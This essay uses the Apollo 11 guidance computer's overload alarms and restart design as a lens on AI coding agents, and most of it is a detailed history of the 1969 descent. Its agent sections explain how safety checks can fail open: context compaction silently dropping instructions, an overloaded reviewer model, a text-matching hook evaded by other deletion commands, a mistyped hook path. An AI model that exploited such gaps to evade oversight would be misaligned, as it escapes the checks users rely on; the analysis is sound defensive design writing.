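# Apollo 11's overload alarms as a model for AI agents under load

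## How a flight computer and an AI agent can be overloaded

When Apollo 11's lunar module landed on the Moon on July 20, 1969, its guidance computer had more work than it could finish. The computer raised an alarm five times during the descent, and each time it recovered and kept guiding the lander. Engineers often cite the landing as proof that an overloaded system should drop its least important work and carry on with the rest. That advice is also appealing for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out long tasks with little supervision. An agent that runs out of computing time or room for text may lose the checks that keep it from doing damage.

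A system with more work than capacity has to stop doing some of it. A programmer can choose what to drop months ahead, or a scheduling rule or a person watching can determine it in the moment. What to drop and who should decide depend largely on what the system consists of and which resource has run out.

### The lunar module's computer

The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory designed and programmed the computer for NASA. It weighed 70 pounds and drew about 55 watts. According to *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (Eyles, 2004), written by one of the computer's programmers, it had 36K words of read-only memory for the program and 2K words that the program could change as it ran. Each word was 15 bits plus a check bit. The single processor took about 23 microseconds to add two numbers. A vector cross product, a routine step in navigation, took about 5 milliseconds in the slower of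 the computer's two programming languages.

The flight computer had one processor, so it could run only one computation at a time, but a landing needed navigation, steering, throttle control, radar readings and displays more or less at once. One known solution was a fixed timetable, which engineers called a "boxcar" design, where each function gets a repeating time slot. Eyles calls such a system brittle because it breaks down completely as soon as one function overruns its slot. Hal Laning, who designed the lunar module's scheduling in the mid-1960s, used priorities instead. Programmers divided the software into jobs of any length and gave each job a numerical priority. A program called the Executive always ran the waiting job with the highest number. If a higher-numbered job turned up, the Executive suspended the current job and returned to it later.

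MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a letter written to NASA two weeks after the flight, gives the numbers for the landing. The job that read altitude from the landing radar had priority 32. It could interrupt SERVICER, the long job that handled navigation, guidance and engine commands, which had priority 20. The radar job ran for about a millisecond, slept for about 80 milliseconds while the radar pulses went out, then ran for another millisecond.

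Priority in this sense determines only the order in which jobs run. A job's criticality is how bad it would be if the job never finished, and a job can have high criticality but low priority. SERVICER was a long job on which the landing depended, but it could be given a low priority number because the jobs that could interrupt it were all short.

Some work bypassed the Executive's queue. Very short pieces of code called tasks ran at set times. Every two seconds, for instance, a task read the accelerometers and then requested a new SERVICER job to process the readings. Hardware interrupts for the autopilot, the radio links and the astronauts' keyboard could also pause the running code at almost any point.

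A suspended job needs somewhere to keep its half-finished results. The Executive gave every job a core set of 12 memory words, and jobs that did vector calculations got a further 43 words, called a VAC (vector accumulator) area. The lunar module's computer had eight core sets and five VAC areas, which together took up about 310 of its 2,000 or so changeable words. At most eight jobs could therefore exist at once, and at most five of them could use a VAC area. A job kept its memory from the moment it started until it finished, even while it was asleep or waiting.

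Because of that last rule, a shortage of processor time can lead to a shortage of memory. If programs request jobs faster than the processor completes them, unfinished jobs pile up, each holding its core set, until the Executive cannot meet a new request.

The Executive could have been designed to kill the lowest-priority waiting job and give its memory to the new job. George Cherry, who directed the lunar module software project at the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory and signed the letter, rejected this. His reasons were that the Executive would be making decisions that affected the mission and might discard a job that was "low-priority but nonetheless crucial." Instead, his laboratory had programmers register in advance which work should resume after a software restart had cleared everything.

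### An AI agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. To open a file or send an email, it needs tools, which are functions that other software runs for it, and a harness, the ordinary software that connects the model to those tools. Microsoft's *Agent Harness in Agent Framework* (2026) describes the harness as the layer between a model's reasoning and real execution, whose tasks include handling approval steps and managing long sessions.

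An AI agent runs in a loop. *How the agent loop works*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a model that evaluates the request, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is done. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical example from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. Each result goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step.

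All of this text accumulates in the context window, the limited amount that a model can take in at one time. Claude Code's context holds the conversation, the files the agent has read, the output of its commands and any standing instructions. Developers measure context in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The smallest window among the models studied in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) was 400,000 tokens, and others held a million. Agents now work for hours at a stretch, though, and a single long task can produce several hundred thousand tokens.

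When the context is nearly full, usually at 90 to 95% of the limit, most harnesses compact it. The harness has the model summarize the work so far, then discards the old context and starts a new one from the summary. Some harnesses also keep the latest exchanges word for word, or replace old tool output with a short placeholder. Salle and colleagues point out that most of these methods lose information by design.

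What survives compaction depends largely on what the model happens to include in its summary, though a Claude Code user can give guidance on what to keep. This is quite unlike Cherry's answer to "who decides?" Anthropic cautions that the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed early instructions. These can include side constraints, which are standing instructions on how to do a task, such as "ask before deleting," because a user tends to type them once at the start.

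### Out of time, or out of room

An agent can therefore be overloaded in two ways. Computing time may run short, leaving less capacity to check what the agent does, or the agent's context may be full.

Computing time runs short when too many requests reach the company that runs the model, when a customer hits a rate limit, or when a response misses its deadline. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's error messages covers all three cases. The harness retries a request after many kinds of temporary fault, up to ten times at growing intervals, before it reports an error. Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model, so the model that reviews an agent's actions can be overloaded while the model that proposes them works normally.

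Human attention is checking capacity too. An agent that stops to ask permission for every command uses up the patience of the person answering. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of the permission prompts they see, and the company worries that after enough prompts people stop looking closely. (The 93% doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may well deserve a yes.)

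Waiting and retrying makes sense when a service is overloaded, because it may recover in a minute. But a request that exceeds the context limit will keep failing until it is shortened. Even compaction may not be enough. If one file is so large that it refills the context right after each summary, Claude Code stops after a few attempts and shows an error.

The two shortages can also cause each other. The lunar module's computer ran short of memory because it lacked the time to finish jobs, and unfinished jobs kept their core sets. In an agent, a second model that reviews actions has to read at least part of the conversation and has its own context limit. Once the conversation exceeds that limit, the review cannot run, even if computing power is free. Conversely, the usual form of compaction requires a call to a model, so an overloaded service can delay compaction and leave the context full.

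### Shedding load and failing open

Engineers call it load shedding when an overloaded system deliberately skips some work so that other work can finish. An electricity company sheds load when it cuts off a few neighborhoods for an hour to keep the rest of the grid running. Graceful degradation is an outcome in which a system under stress loses less important functions and keeps the essential ones. A phone with a nearly empty battery dims its screen and stops fetching email in the background, but it can still make a call. Load shedding doesn't guarantee graceful degradation, because the system may drop something essential, as when a power company cuts off a district that contains a hospital.

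The other two terms describe what happens when a check cannot run. If the check fails open, the action goes ahead anyway, just as the magnetic lock on an office fire exit releases in a power cut so that people can get out. If it fails closed, the action is blocked, just as a bank vault stays locked when the power goes. The blogger finisky argues in *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier* that most software fails open because its makers put the user's experience first. The better choice depends on whether wrongly blocking an action or wrongly permitting it would do more harm.

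### Where a safety check can live

A safety check, broadly, is anything that can block, correct or report an agent's action. It can be text in the agent's context, a second model, or fixed code in the harness. Its location largely determines how it behaves under load.

The simplest check is an instruction in the context not to do something. It needs no separate component, so it cannot time out or hit a rate limit independently of the agent. But when the context fills up, compaction can drop the instruction without raising an error. The agent then continues without the rule, so in practice the check fails open. Claude Code users can reduce this risk by keeping lasting rules in a file that the harness loads in every session, and Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* shows how to make the harness reinsert chosen text after every compaction. Even then, the rule works only if the model follows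 it.

A second model can block an agent's action from outside, which a written instruction cannot do. Claude Code uses one in auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions would start in this mode from August 14, 2026. As Anthropic describes the design, the reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and it removes tool output because hostile instructions might be hidden there. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans toward blocking, and it reasons at length only if that judgment flags the action.

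Many actions never reach the reviewer. The harness allows file reads and searches because they cannot change anything, and it allows edits inside the project folder because a user can inspect and reverse them later. Anthropic rations its checking capacity by how much harm an action could do, even when nothing is overloaded. This criterion is closer to criticality than to priority in the Apollo sense.

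When the reviewing model is overloaded, rate-limited or too slow, Claude Code does not run the action. The agent can try again after a few seconds or continue with work that only reads files. When the conversation is too long to review and the harness cannot shorten it, the user gets an ordinary permission prompt in an interactive session, while in an unattended run the action generally doesn't happen. Anthropic also describes a form of review that runs on its servers and ends the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. In the terms above, the reviewer fails closed or hands over to a person. This is cautious, but either work stalls or the decision requires the human attention that auto mode was meant to spare.

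Of these checks, fixed code in the harness is the least intelligent and the least affected by a full context. Claude Code lets users attach scripts, called hooks, that run before a tool call and can block it. One example in Anthropic's *Hooks reference* blocks any command containing "rm -rf", which on Unix systems deletes a folder and everything in it without asking. The script doesn't depend on the conversation, so compaction can't erase it, and it needs hardly any computing time. But it only matches text, so a command that deletes the same folder by other means would pass.

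Such a script can still fail if it crashes, exceeds its time limit (ten minutes by default for this kind of hook), or isn't at the path given in the settings file. In most of these cases, Claude Code lets the tool call continue to any remaining permission checks unless the user has set the "onFailure" option to "block." With that setting, a mistyped path stops every command the hook covers, so the user finds out almost at once. Without it, the same typo leaves a safety check that looks installed but never runs, and the only sign is an error notice in the session's transcript.

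## The five alarms during the Apollo 11 descent

The lunar module's descent engine lit about 50,000 feet above the Moon, and the lander touched down twelve and a half minutes later. A guidance program called P63 flew the first part, the braking phase, whose only purpose was to reduce horizontal speed. A little above 7,000 feet, P64 took over and pitched the lander forward so that the astronauts could see where they were going. For the last stretch, Neil Armstrong, the commander, could select P66, which let him steer by hand while the computer held the rate of descent he set.

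The alarms came in two groups, with more than three minutes between them. The times below are from the letter that Cherry signed for the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory. NASA's *Apollo 11 Mission Report* (1969) gives the same times to within about a second. The altitudes are approximate.

| Seconds after ignition | Alarm | Program | Altitude (feet) | Extra altitude display running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
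| 316 | 1202 | P63 | 33,500 | Yes |
| 356 | 1202 | P63 | 27,000 | Yes |
| 552 | 1201 | P64 | 3,000 | No |
| 578 | 1202 | P64 | 1,500 | No |
| 594 | 1202 | P64 | 770 | No |

Code 1202 meant that a program had requested a job when no core set was free. Code 1201 meant the same for VAC areas. Both led to a software restart.

### Two signals out of step

The extra work came from the rendezvous radar, which had no part in the landing. It was there to help the astronauts find the command module in lunar orbit after they left the surface. A separate landing radar measured height above the ground. The rendezvous radar's mode switch had three positions. The guidance computer controlled the antenna in the LGC position, while the crew controlled it without the computer in AUTO and SLEW.

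The checklist had the crew set the switch to AUTO just before the descent program started. According to the Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal, an annotated transcript of the landing, Armstrong moved it to SLEW about two and a half minutes after ignition. One of the Journal's commentators blames the alarms on that move, but Eyles and Cherry both write that AUTO had the same effect.

Accounts differ on why the radar was on. The historian Hersch writes in *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* that Buzz Aldrin, the lunar module pilot, wanted data from both radars in case the crew had to abort. Eyles thinks the radar was on only to keep it warm for an abort, with the switch in AUTO or SLEW so that the antenna wouldn't move needlessly. Armstrong said in NASA's *Apollo 11 Technical Crew Debriefing* (1969) that the crew had flown every simulation this way. The simulations never revealed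 the problem because the simulators did not reproduce the electrical connection that caused it.

The antenna turned on two axes. A sensor on each axis took in an 800-hertz alternating current and returned a signal that varied with the angle. A converter compared this signal with an 800-hertz reference and raised or lowered a counter in the computer by one for each small change of angle. When the switch was set to LGC, the guidance system supplied both the sensors' current and the reference. In AUTO or SLEW, a different electronics box supplied the sensors' current.

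The two supplies had the same frequency, but their peaks did not coincide. The offset depended on when the computer, which always powered up later, began sending its synchronizing signal, so it was a matter of chance on each flight and constant from then on. The worst offsets were near a quarter or three quarters of a cycle, and Eyles concludes that Apollo 11 evidently had one of these. The signals reaching the converters then matched no angle, so the converters never settled. Each drove its counter up or down almost continuously, at up to 6,400 counts a second.

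Each count took one memory cycle of the processor, 11.72 microseconds, during which the processor could do nothing else. For the two counters together:

2 × 6,400 = 12,800 counts per second

12,800 × 11.72 microseconds ≈ 0.15 seconds lost in every second, or 15%

Grumman, the company that built the lander, tried to reproduce the fault after the flight and found a maximum loss of 13.36%. Its engineers found that even in the worst case the counters briefly dropped below their top rate, so this figure corresponds to about 11,400 counts a second instead of 12,800. Simulations with that loss produced alarms like those in flight, and Eyles considers 13.36% the best documented estimate. Cherry's 15% is better read as an upper limit.

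NASA's mission report explains that counter pulses had the highest priority in the computer. Each pulse suspended whatever job was running. The computer could delay or drop guidance work, but it could not block the radar's pulses, which were useless. The Journal's commentary also says that the computer treated the radar data as secondary and ignored it in favor of more important work, an error that matters for anyone who wants to copy the design.

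The fault began with the specification for the connection, which required the two supplies to share a frequency but did not mention phase. Engineers found the resulting problem while testing an earlier lunar module at the launch site and wrote it up, but nobody corrected it. According to Cherry's letter, some people knew how the radar connection behaved, and a great many knew what a 15% loss of processor time would do to the landing program, but "These folks never got together on the subject."

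### A few hundredths of a second short

Cherry's team had expected that something unforeseen might take up processor time. They called this time loss, or TLOSS, and simulated it by taking time away from the landing program without specifying a cause. They then adjusted the code and the length of the guidance cycle until the program could lose about 10% of its time without an alarm, even with an extra display running. The fault during the Apollo 11 descent exceeded this margin. A larger margin would have required a longer cycle or faster code that used more memory.

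Early in the braking phase, the computer had over 15% of its time to spare. The radar fault was already present, but nobody noticed because the computer had enough spare time to handle it. At 286 seconds, the landing radar locked on to the surface. Converting its measurements into the coordinates used for navigation reduced the spare time to perhaps 13%, roughly what the fault was taking.

At 304 seconds Aldrin keyed in Verb 16 Noun 68. Astronauts gave the computer commands in pairs of numbers, a verb for the action and a noun for the data. Verb 16 produced a continuously updated display, and Noun 68 included the difference between the altitudes measured by the radar and calculated by the computer. This display cut the computer's spare time to 10% or less.

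In a two-second guidance cycle, 10% is 200 milliseconds and a loss of 13.36% is 267 milliseconds, so the computer was at least 67 milliseconds short in every cycle.

The shortage affected SERVICER, which had the lowest priority of the landing jobs. The computer requested the next copy of SERVICER on schedule even if the current one still needed a few hundredths of a second to finish. The Executive then had to find a second core set and VAC area, and the new copy didn't finish either. The first alarm came 12 seconds, or about six cycles, after Aldrin called up the display. He called it up again at 346 seconds, and the second alarm came 10 seconds later.

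Cherry inferred the pile-up from the list of jobs, since he could not observe it directly. Only eight jobs could run during the landing, and only three of them used a VAC area. Some of the eight could never run at the same time. With one copy of each, the computer could not have run out of either kind of memory, so there must have been several copies of at least one job. SERVICER was the obvious candidate. Cherry thought two, three or even four copies of it might have been waiting when the 1201 alarm came.

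The order of work inside SERVICER limited the damage. Each copy did navigation first, then guidance, then commands to the throttle and autopilot, and finally displays. When copies ran late, the autopilot might receive old commands, but the computer's record of the lander's position and speed was unlikely to be affected. An overload that cut off the beginning of each cycle instead of the end would have been much more dangerous.

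### What the restarts could and could not fix

After each of the first two alarms, the restart resumed only the newest copy of SERVICER and discarded the older unfinished copies. It also removed Aldrin's display, which the programmers had not marked for recovery. The screen returned to the standard braking-phase display, and the computer again had roughly enough time for its work. People who cite Apollo 11 as an example of load shedding usually mean these restarts.

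The relief would last only if nobody asked for the display again. Aldrin had good reasons to ask for it, and when he did, the alarm came back. He noticed the pattern and told Houston that the alarm seemed to appear whenever 16/68 was up. There were no more alarms from then until P64 began.

P64 added calculations that let Armstrong move the landing site with his hand controller. With these, the essential work alone left less than 10% of the computer's time free. There was no optional display for a restart to remove, so each restart cleared the queue, the same essential jobs started again, and the queue refilled. The second alarm in P64 came 26 seconds after the first, and the third 16 seconds after that. At the debriefing, Aldrin pointed out that 1668 had not been up when the 1201 alarm came. He wondered whether the key Armstrong pressed to enable the landing-site controls had created extra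 activity, which is close to Eyles's explanation.

Cherry wrote that clearing out dispensable work can cure a temporary overload, but "A permanent overload is the very dangerous situation."

The last three restarts were still useful. Cherry judged that without them the program would have become hopelessly snarled. Each one kept the guidance working for some seconds, and NASA's mission report found that the alarms had not degraded any guidance or control function. But restarting was a way to cope with the overload only briefly, and nearly three minutes remained before touchdown.

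Armstrong's changes of control mode ended the overload. Roughly ten seconds after the fifth alarm, at about 650 feet, he switched the autopilot from automatic to attitude hold, a mode in which he set the lander's tilt with a joystick and the computer had less to calculate. About ten seconds later he entered P66, which required even less computation, and the remaining 2 minutes and 20 seconds of the descent passed without an alarm.

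Armstrong switched out of automatic because it was taking him toward a crater surrounded by boulders and he wanted to fly over it, not because he was trying to help the computer. An earlier episode fits Eyles's view that the control mode mattered. Near the start of P64, Armstrong had tried attitude hold for about ten seconds to test the controls, and the 1201 alarm came 15 seconds after he returned to automatic. That is only one instance, and the timing could be coincidence.

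So the overload eased in P63 when the computer dropped a display, and it ended in P64 when a person took over part of the flying.

### The decision to continue

The controllers in Houston were ready for the alarms because they had recently mishandled one in a simulation. On July 5, 1969, eleven days before launch, the simulation supervisor, Richard Koos, deliberately included a 1201 alarm in a practice landing. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, could not work out what it meant and called an abort. According to Hersch, Koos reprimanded Bales and the flight director, Gene Kranz, for aborting, and gave the team four more hours of training the next day on program alarms alone.

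Bales also took part in a review of the computer's alarms, which classed 1202 as a "go", meaning the landing could continue, unless the alarm came too often or the lander strayed from its trajectory. Controllers could judge both conditions from the ground without knowing the cause of the alarm, which none of them knew during the landing. Eyles was listening in Cambridge with other MIT engineers, and the programmers there could tell only that something was taking up processor time.

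George Silver, an expert on the guidance system who was watching at home on television, worked out the cause of the alarms. He remembered the radar fault from tests of the earlier lander. After the team in Cambridge analyzed it further, Silver reached MIT's representatives in Houston the next morning, less than an hour before the astronauts were due to leave the Moon.

Even with this preparation, the first answer came 27 seconds after Armstrong reported a program alarm, according to the Journal's transcript. In that time Armstrong read out the code and then asked, with some urgency, for an explanation. Two specialists in a back room, Jack Garman of NASA and Russ Larson of MIT, had to give their opinion before Bales gave his. Larson gave a thumbs-up and later said he had been too scared to speak. Charlie Duke, the astronaut who relayed messages from mission control, then told Armstrong, "We're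 Go on that alarm." When the 1201 alarm came more than three minutes later, Duke took about six seconds to reply that it was the same type and they were still "go".

Three alarms in 42 seconds was arguably "too often", but the trajectory still looked right, and the controllers called "go" every time.

The crew had not received the same preparation. Aldrin, whose job was to watch the computer, recalled years later that nobody had told him which alarms were safe to fly with, and that he was "very much in the dark" when the first one came. He and Armstrong had a code and a warning light, and the lander still seemed to respond properly. Armstrong added that they had come that far and wanted to land, which also helps explain why they carried on.

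### Where the crew was looking

A commander would normally spend the start of P64 studying the ground. Armstrong's window had a scale marked on it, and the computer displayed an angle that Aldrin read aloud. Armstrong could look along the scale at that angle to see where the automatic landing would put them, and he could shift the target if he didn't like the spot.

The crew could not look out properly at the landing area until they were below 2,000 feet. Armstrong said at the debriefing that their concern before then was not the landing area but "whether we could continue at all." Most of their attention went to clearing alarms and making sure they still had control. Eyles reports that Armstrong's heart rate rose from 120 to 150 during these alarms. NASA's mission report otherwise expresses little concern about the alarms, but it concludes that they interfered with the crew's early assessment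 of the approach.

It's hard to say how much the alarms affected the landing. Armstrong had noticed from landmarks before the first alarm that the lander was going to land several miles too far downrange, so the alarms did not send it toward the boulders. Paul Fjeld, one of the Journal's commentators, believes the landing scale would have been of little use anyway, because fuel sloshing in the tanks kept rocking the lander. But Armstrong lost much of the time he would have had to choose a site calmly, and he chose one at low altitude with limited fuel. The computer kept guidance running through the overload, but each alarm took attention from two people who were already busy.

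### The check that the restart removed

The display that Aldrin lost showed the difference between the computer's altitude estimate and the landing radar's measurement. The crew and Houston used this difference, which the engineers called Delta-H, to decide whether to accept the radar readings. The computer estimated altitude by adding up measured accelerations from a known starting point, so its errors grew with time. The radar measured altitude directly but could also be wrong, so the software did not use its readings until the crew accepted them with Houston's agreement.

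(The Journal's commentary describes Noun 68 as showing distance to the landing site, time remaining and velocity. Eyles, who worked on the software, puts the altitude difference in its third line. He is probably right, since the astronauts were talking about exactly that number around both alarms.)

According to the transcript, Armstrong asked just before reporting the first alarm whether Houston could see the crew's Delta-H, and Duke confirmed that it could. Controllers were receiving the figure by radio, so they still had it when the restart removed it from the astronauts' screen. A few seconds later, Duke said that the figure looked good. At 338 seconds, Aldrin entered the command to accept the radar data, about ten seconds before the crew got an answer about the alarm.

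The handover became explicit after the second alarm, when Houston took over the Delta-H check and told the crew so. Aldrin reported the link between the alarm and his display. Six seconds later Duke said, "We'll monitor your Delta-H," and after another ten seconds he reported that it was looking good. *Day 5, part 3*, a separate draft transcript (Woods, MacTaggart and O'Brien, 2009), has the same exchange, with Duke's offer three seconds later.

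The keystroke log attached to Cherry's letter shows that Aldrin called up the display a third time at 374 seconds, about when Duke made his offer. Most accounts leave this out. Six seconds later, the log shows him pressing "Key Release", which returned the screen to the computer's own program. No alarm followed, perhaps because the display had been up for only about half as long as before. Later, Aldrin asked Houston how soon P64 would begin, and Duke told him when 30 seconds remained.

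This was a good substitute, but it had two advantages that a replacement check cannot count on. By the time Duke made his offer, the crew had already accepted the radar data, and the log shows that the difference had shrunk from about 2,900 feet to less than 100. What remained was to confirm that it stayed small. (The figure itself had jumped twice during alarms, which NASA attributes to incomplete radar readings.)

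The other advantage was a working radio link. Contact with the lander had been poor since before ignition, and Duke had reported losing data less than a minute before the first alarm. If the link had failed again after the second alarm, the crew would have had to do without the number or bring back the display and risk another restart.

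## How the computer decided what to restart

The restart brought SERVICER back but took Aldrin's altitude display off the screen. Programmers at the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory had made that choice long before, when they wrote recovery instructions for SERVICER but not for the display. The Executive did not compare the two when it ran out of memory.

### From a refused request to a running program

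The recovery began when a program requested a new job and the Executive had run out of core sets or VAC areas. The Executive turned on the program alarm light, stored the alarm code and passed control to a routine called BAILOUT. Cherry explained in the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory letter that BAILOUT stopped all jobs and timed tasks and restarted only those absolutely required "in the programmer's limited fallible viewpoint."

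The restart cleared every job and task from the two queues, including SERVICER. The restart program then used the phase tables to determine which jobs and tasks to start again and where in its code each should begin. The flight programs recorded their progress in these tables as they ran, so a job usually resumed a little before the point where the restart had interrupted it rather than at its beginning.

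*MIT's Role in Project Apollo* (Johnson and Giller, 1971) describes how the computer kept track of what to restart. Programmers sorted the protected work into restart groups, one for each activity that could be under way independently of the others, such as the repeating navigation cycle or the countdown to engine ignition. Each group had a number, called its phase, that recorded how far the work had got. A phase of zero meant the group had nothing to restart. Any other value pointed to a table entry naming one or two jobs or tasks to start. Since a power failure might corrupt the phase itself, the computer stored each phase twice, once normally and once with every bit reversed. If any pair failed to match, the computer abandoned recovery and performed a "fresh start," which left the guidance system idling.

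Copps (1968) explains in *Recovery from Transient Failures of the Apollo Guidance Computer* that once a job had started, the Executive kept no record of which program it belonged to, so it could not end only one program's jobs. It had to end every job and then restart the ones worth keeping. According to Johnson and Giller, the same restart code also ran in normal operation, whenever an astronaut selected a new program, and it would have run if the crew had aborted the descent.

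Resuming partway through a calculation can introduce errors. Eyles gives the example of a program that adds 1 to a stored value, X. Suppose X is 5. The program changes it to 6, and then a restart sends the program back to a point before the addition. It adds 1 again, and X becomes 7. The programmers prevented this by splitting the step in two and registering a waypoint, the place to resume, between the halves:

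```
NEW_X = X + 1
register waypoint
X = NEW_X
```

If the restart comes before the waypoint, X is still 5, and the program computes 6 again. If it comes after, the program copies 6 from NEW_X into X, which it can safely repeat any number of times.

Programmers had to find every part of the protected code that would do damage if repeated. Copps describes plans for a program that would flag code that overwrote a memory location it had already read, as the unsafe version of this example does. But nobody had worked out a complete set of rules for such a checker, and it would have slowed the simulations greatly. The laboratory relied on deliberately causing restarts and watching what happened. Its simulator had a restart button, and Eyles remembers the engineers pressing it at random, almost hoping to find one more bug.

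The bookkeeping probably also explains why the computer restarted only the newest copy of SERVICER, because each new copy would have updated the same group's phase.

The restart could bring back only work that had recovery instructions, which Cherry called "a two-edged sword." If a programmer had forgotten to register a crucial job for recovery, the restart would have removed it, as it did Aldrin's display.

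### What the priority numbers meant

Cherry attached to the letter a table of the jobs that could run during the landing. Seven of them are below, from lowest to highest starting priority.

| Job | What it did | VAC area | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERVICER | Navigation, guidance, throttle and autopilot commands | Yes | 20, at times 24 |
| MAKEPLAY | Displays set up by SERVICER | Yes | 20 |
| 1/GYRO | Compensation for the gyroscopes | No | 21 |
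| CHARIN | Interpretation of each keystroke | No | 30 |
| LRHJOB | Landing-radar range reading | No | 32 |
| LRVJOB | Landing-radar velocity reading | No | 32 |
| HIGATJOB | Repositioning of the landing-radar antenna | Yes | 32, later 23 |

The eighth job, MONDO, updated Aldrin's altitude display. Eyles writes that SERVICER had the lowest priority of the jobs active during the descent, so MONDO's priority must have been at least as high.

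SERVICER, the guidance job, was at the bottom of the priority list, ten places below the job that read the keyboard. The jobs above it were short and hardly delayed it. If the priorities had been reversed, SERVICER could have delayed a radar reading for much of its two-second cycle.

Programmers also used priority as a lock to keep jobs from interfering with each other, so a higher priority did not always mean a more important job. SERVICER and HIGATJOB each called a subroutine that used the same few memory registers, and if one had interrupted the other at that point, it could have overwritten the other's numbers. SERVICER therefore raised its own priority to 24 before it used the registers, so that HIGATJOB, which had dropped to 23 by then, could not interrupt it. If HIGATJOB reached the registers first, SERVICER had to wait because its priority was still 20.

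Cherry's rejected design, in which the Executive would kill the lowest-priority waiting job, looks worse given the priorities in this table. Suppose that unfinished copies of SERVICER have filled the core sets and a radar job at priority 32 needs one. The lowest priority among the waiting jobs is 20, so the Executive kills either a copy of SERVICER or MAKEPLAY. It may kill an old copy of SERVICER that is no longer needed, but it could also kill the current one, because both have the same priority. Nor does the optional display have a lower priority that would cause it to be removed first.

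Cherry also considered letting the Executive turn away a new job that ranked below those already waiting. During the landing, that rule could have turned away a new SERVICER, which could not outrank any other job. SERVICER fits Cherry's phrase, "low-priority but nonetheless crucial," better than any other job on the list. Also, killing a job that had only a core set would not free a VAC area for a job that needed one.

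Whether a program survived an overload depended on its restart protection, not its priority. Restart protection was the code and tables that let a program resume after a restart, and it listed what to bring back without ranking it.

### The popular account

The best-known description of the alarms comes from Margaret Hamilton, who directed Apollo flight computer programming at the laboratory. ABC News' *Margaret Hamilton, who led a software team for NASA's Apollo program, dies* (2026) credits her with leading the team behind the onboard software for the crewed missions. In January 1971, the trade magazine Datamation ran an article by Daniel McCracken that cited the landing as a computer foul-up that had nearly forced an abort. In her reply that March, Hamilton wrote that the computer had prevented an abort (Datamation, 1971). She explained that spurious radar data was taking 15% of the computer's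 time, and that the software detected the overload and its response was "to eliminate lower priority tasks and re-establish the more important ones."

Hamilton's description is a fair summary of the first two alarms if "lower priority" is read as ordinary English. The restart kept the work needed for landing and dropped an optional display. The recovery programs, which she also mentioned, determined what to restart. She was correcting a magazine's readers in a few paragraphs and had no reason to explain the Executive's numbering. But an engineer who built a system using the scheduler's sense of "lower priority" would rank every job and drop the lowest first, which on the lunar module would have been guidance.

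The summary fits the last three alarms less well, because the computer then had no optional display to drop.

Hamilton blamed the radar switch setting on an error in the checklist. Eyles once gave the same explanation but later withdrew it, arguing that the setting would have been harmless if the electrical connection had been properly specified.

Later retellings have kept the sentence about priority but omitted much of what surrounded it. Spicer (2017) quotes the letter in *2017 CHM Fellow Margaret Hamilton*, written for the Computer History Museum, but begins after the passage about the radar. Draper, the laboratory's successor, writes in *Margaret Hamilton, Apollo Software Engineer, Named a Fellow by Computer History Museum* that the computer warned the astronauts it was about to eliminate lower-priority tasks. The astronauts actually saw a light and, after a few keystrokes, a four-digit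 code that Aldrin could not interpret. The headline of Space Daily's *During Apollo 11's final descent, the guidance computer flashed 1201 and 1202* (2026) includes the phrase "discarded low-priority work."

Adler (1998), one of the programmers, gives yet another account in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms*. He recalls that the misconfigured switches made the computer repeatedly schedule jobs to process rendezvous-radar data that did not exist. He says these jobs filled the core sets, and the restart brought back the important programs without them. If that were right, Apollo 11 would be a nearly perfect case of load shedding, because the restart would have dropped exactly the work that was causing the overload.

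Adler's account is probably wrong. Cherry and Eyles both trace the lost time to the counter pulses, which never passed through the job queue. Cherry's list of landing jobs, written within about two weeks of the flight, contains no job for the rendezvous radar. The pulses also continued after every restart, because they were not jobs that a restart could clear. Adler was writing from memory nearly thirty years later, and he gives the computer seven core sets, which Cherry says was the number for the command module.

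Adler compares the restart to rebooting a home computer and finding a half-written email back on the screen with its text intact, while the music player that had been running in the background stays closed.

### The plan before the flight

Copps, an engineer at the laboratory, wrote his paper for a conference in August 1968, eleven months before the landing. It mainly covers hardware faults. The computer made nearly 100,000 data transfers a second. With one random error in every 100 billion transfers, a good rate for the time, it would make a mistake about once every million seconds, or 280 hours. Power failures and other outside disturbances were likely to cause faults sooner. Most of these faults would pass at once, so it was worth having the computer resume where it had left off.

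Eyles remembers the work the same way. About a year before Apollo 11, the programmers were told to make the software survive the computer being switched off and on again during a maneuver. He describes its help with overload as a fortunate by-product. But Copps already lists removing a temporary overload among the uses of the restart, so the laboratory had that use in mind by the summer of 1968.

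Copps divides the situations in which the software could not continue into two classes. Most would recur on every retry, so a routine called POODOO abandoned the program and asked the astronaut to choose another. Johnson and Giller give the example of taking the square root of a negative number. A routine called BAILOUT handled the smaller class, which included overload. In these cases a second attempt would probably succeed.

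The reason for that optimism was a group of about thirty auxiliary routines that astronauts could run from the keyboard alongside the main program. Many of these were "extended verbs," commands that did some calculation beyond showing a stored number. The programmers deliberately left extended verbs without restart protection. If one of them had helped cause the overload, the restart would remove it and the main program could carry on. Cherry says the same was true of continuously updated displays such as Aldrin's.

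Apollo 11's computer dropped optional work by design. The designers had planned for an overload caused by the crew asking for too much, but not for a steady drain from outside the job queue that left too little time for even the essential work. Copps claimed that a restart would solve the problem only where an extended verb was partly to blame.

Restart protection was expensive. The restart programs took 1,048 words of the computer's fixed memory, and the instructions that updated the phases took another 334:

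1,048 + 334 = 1,382 words

1,382 ÷ 36,864 ≈ 3.7%

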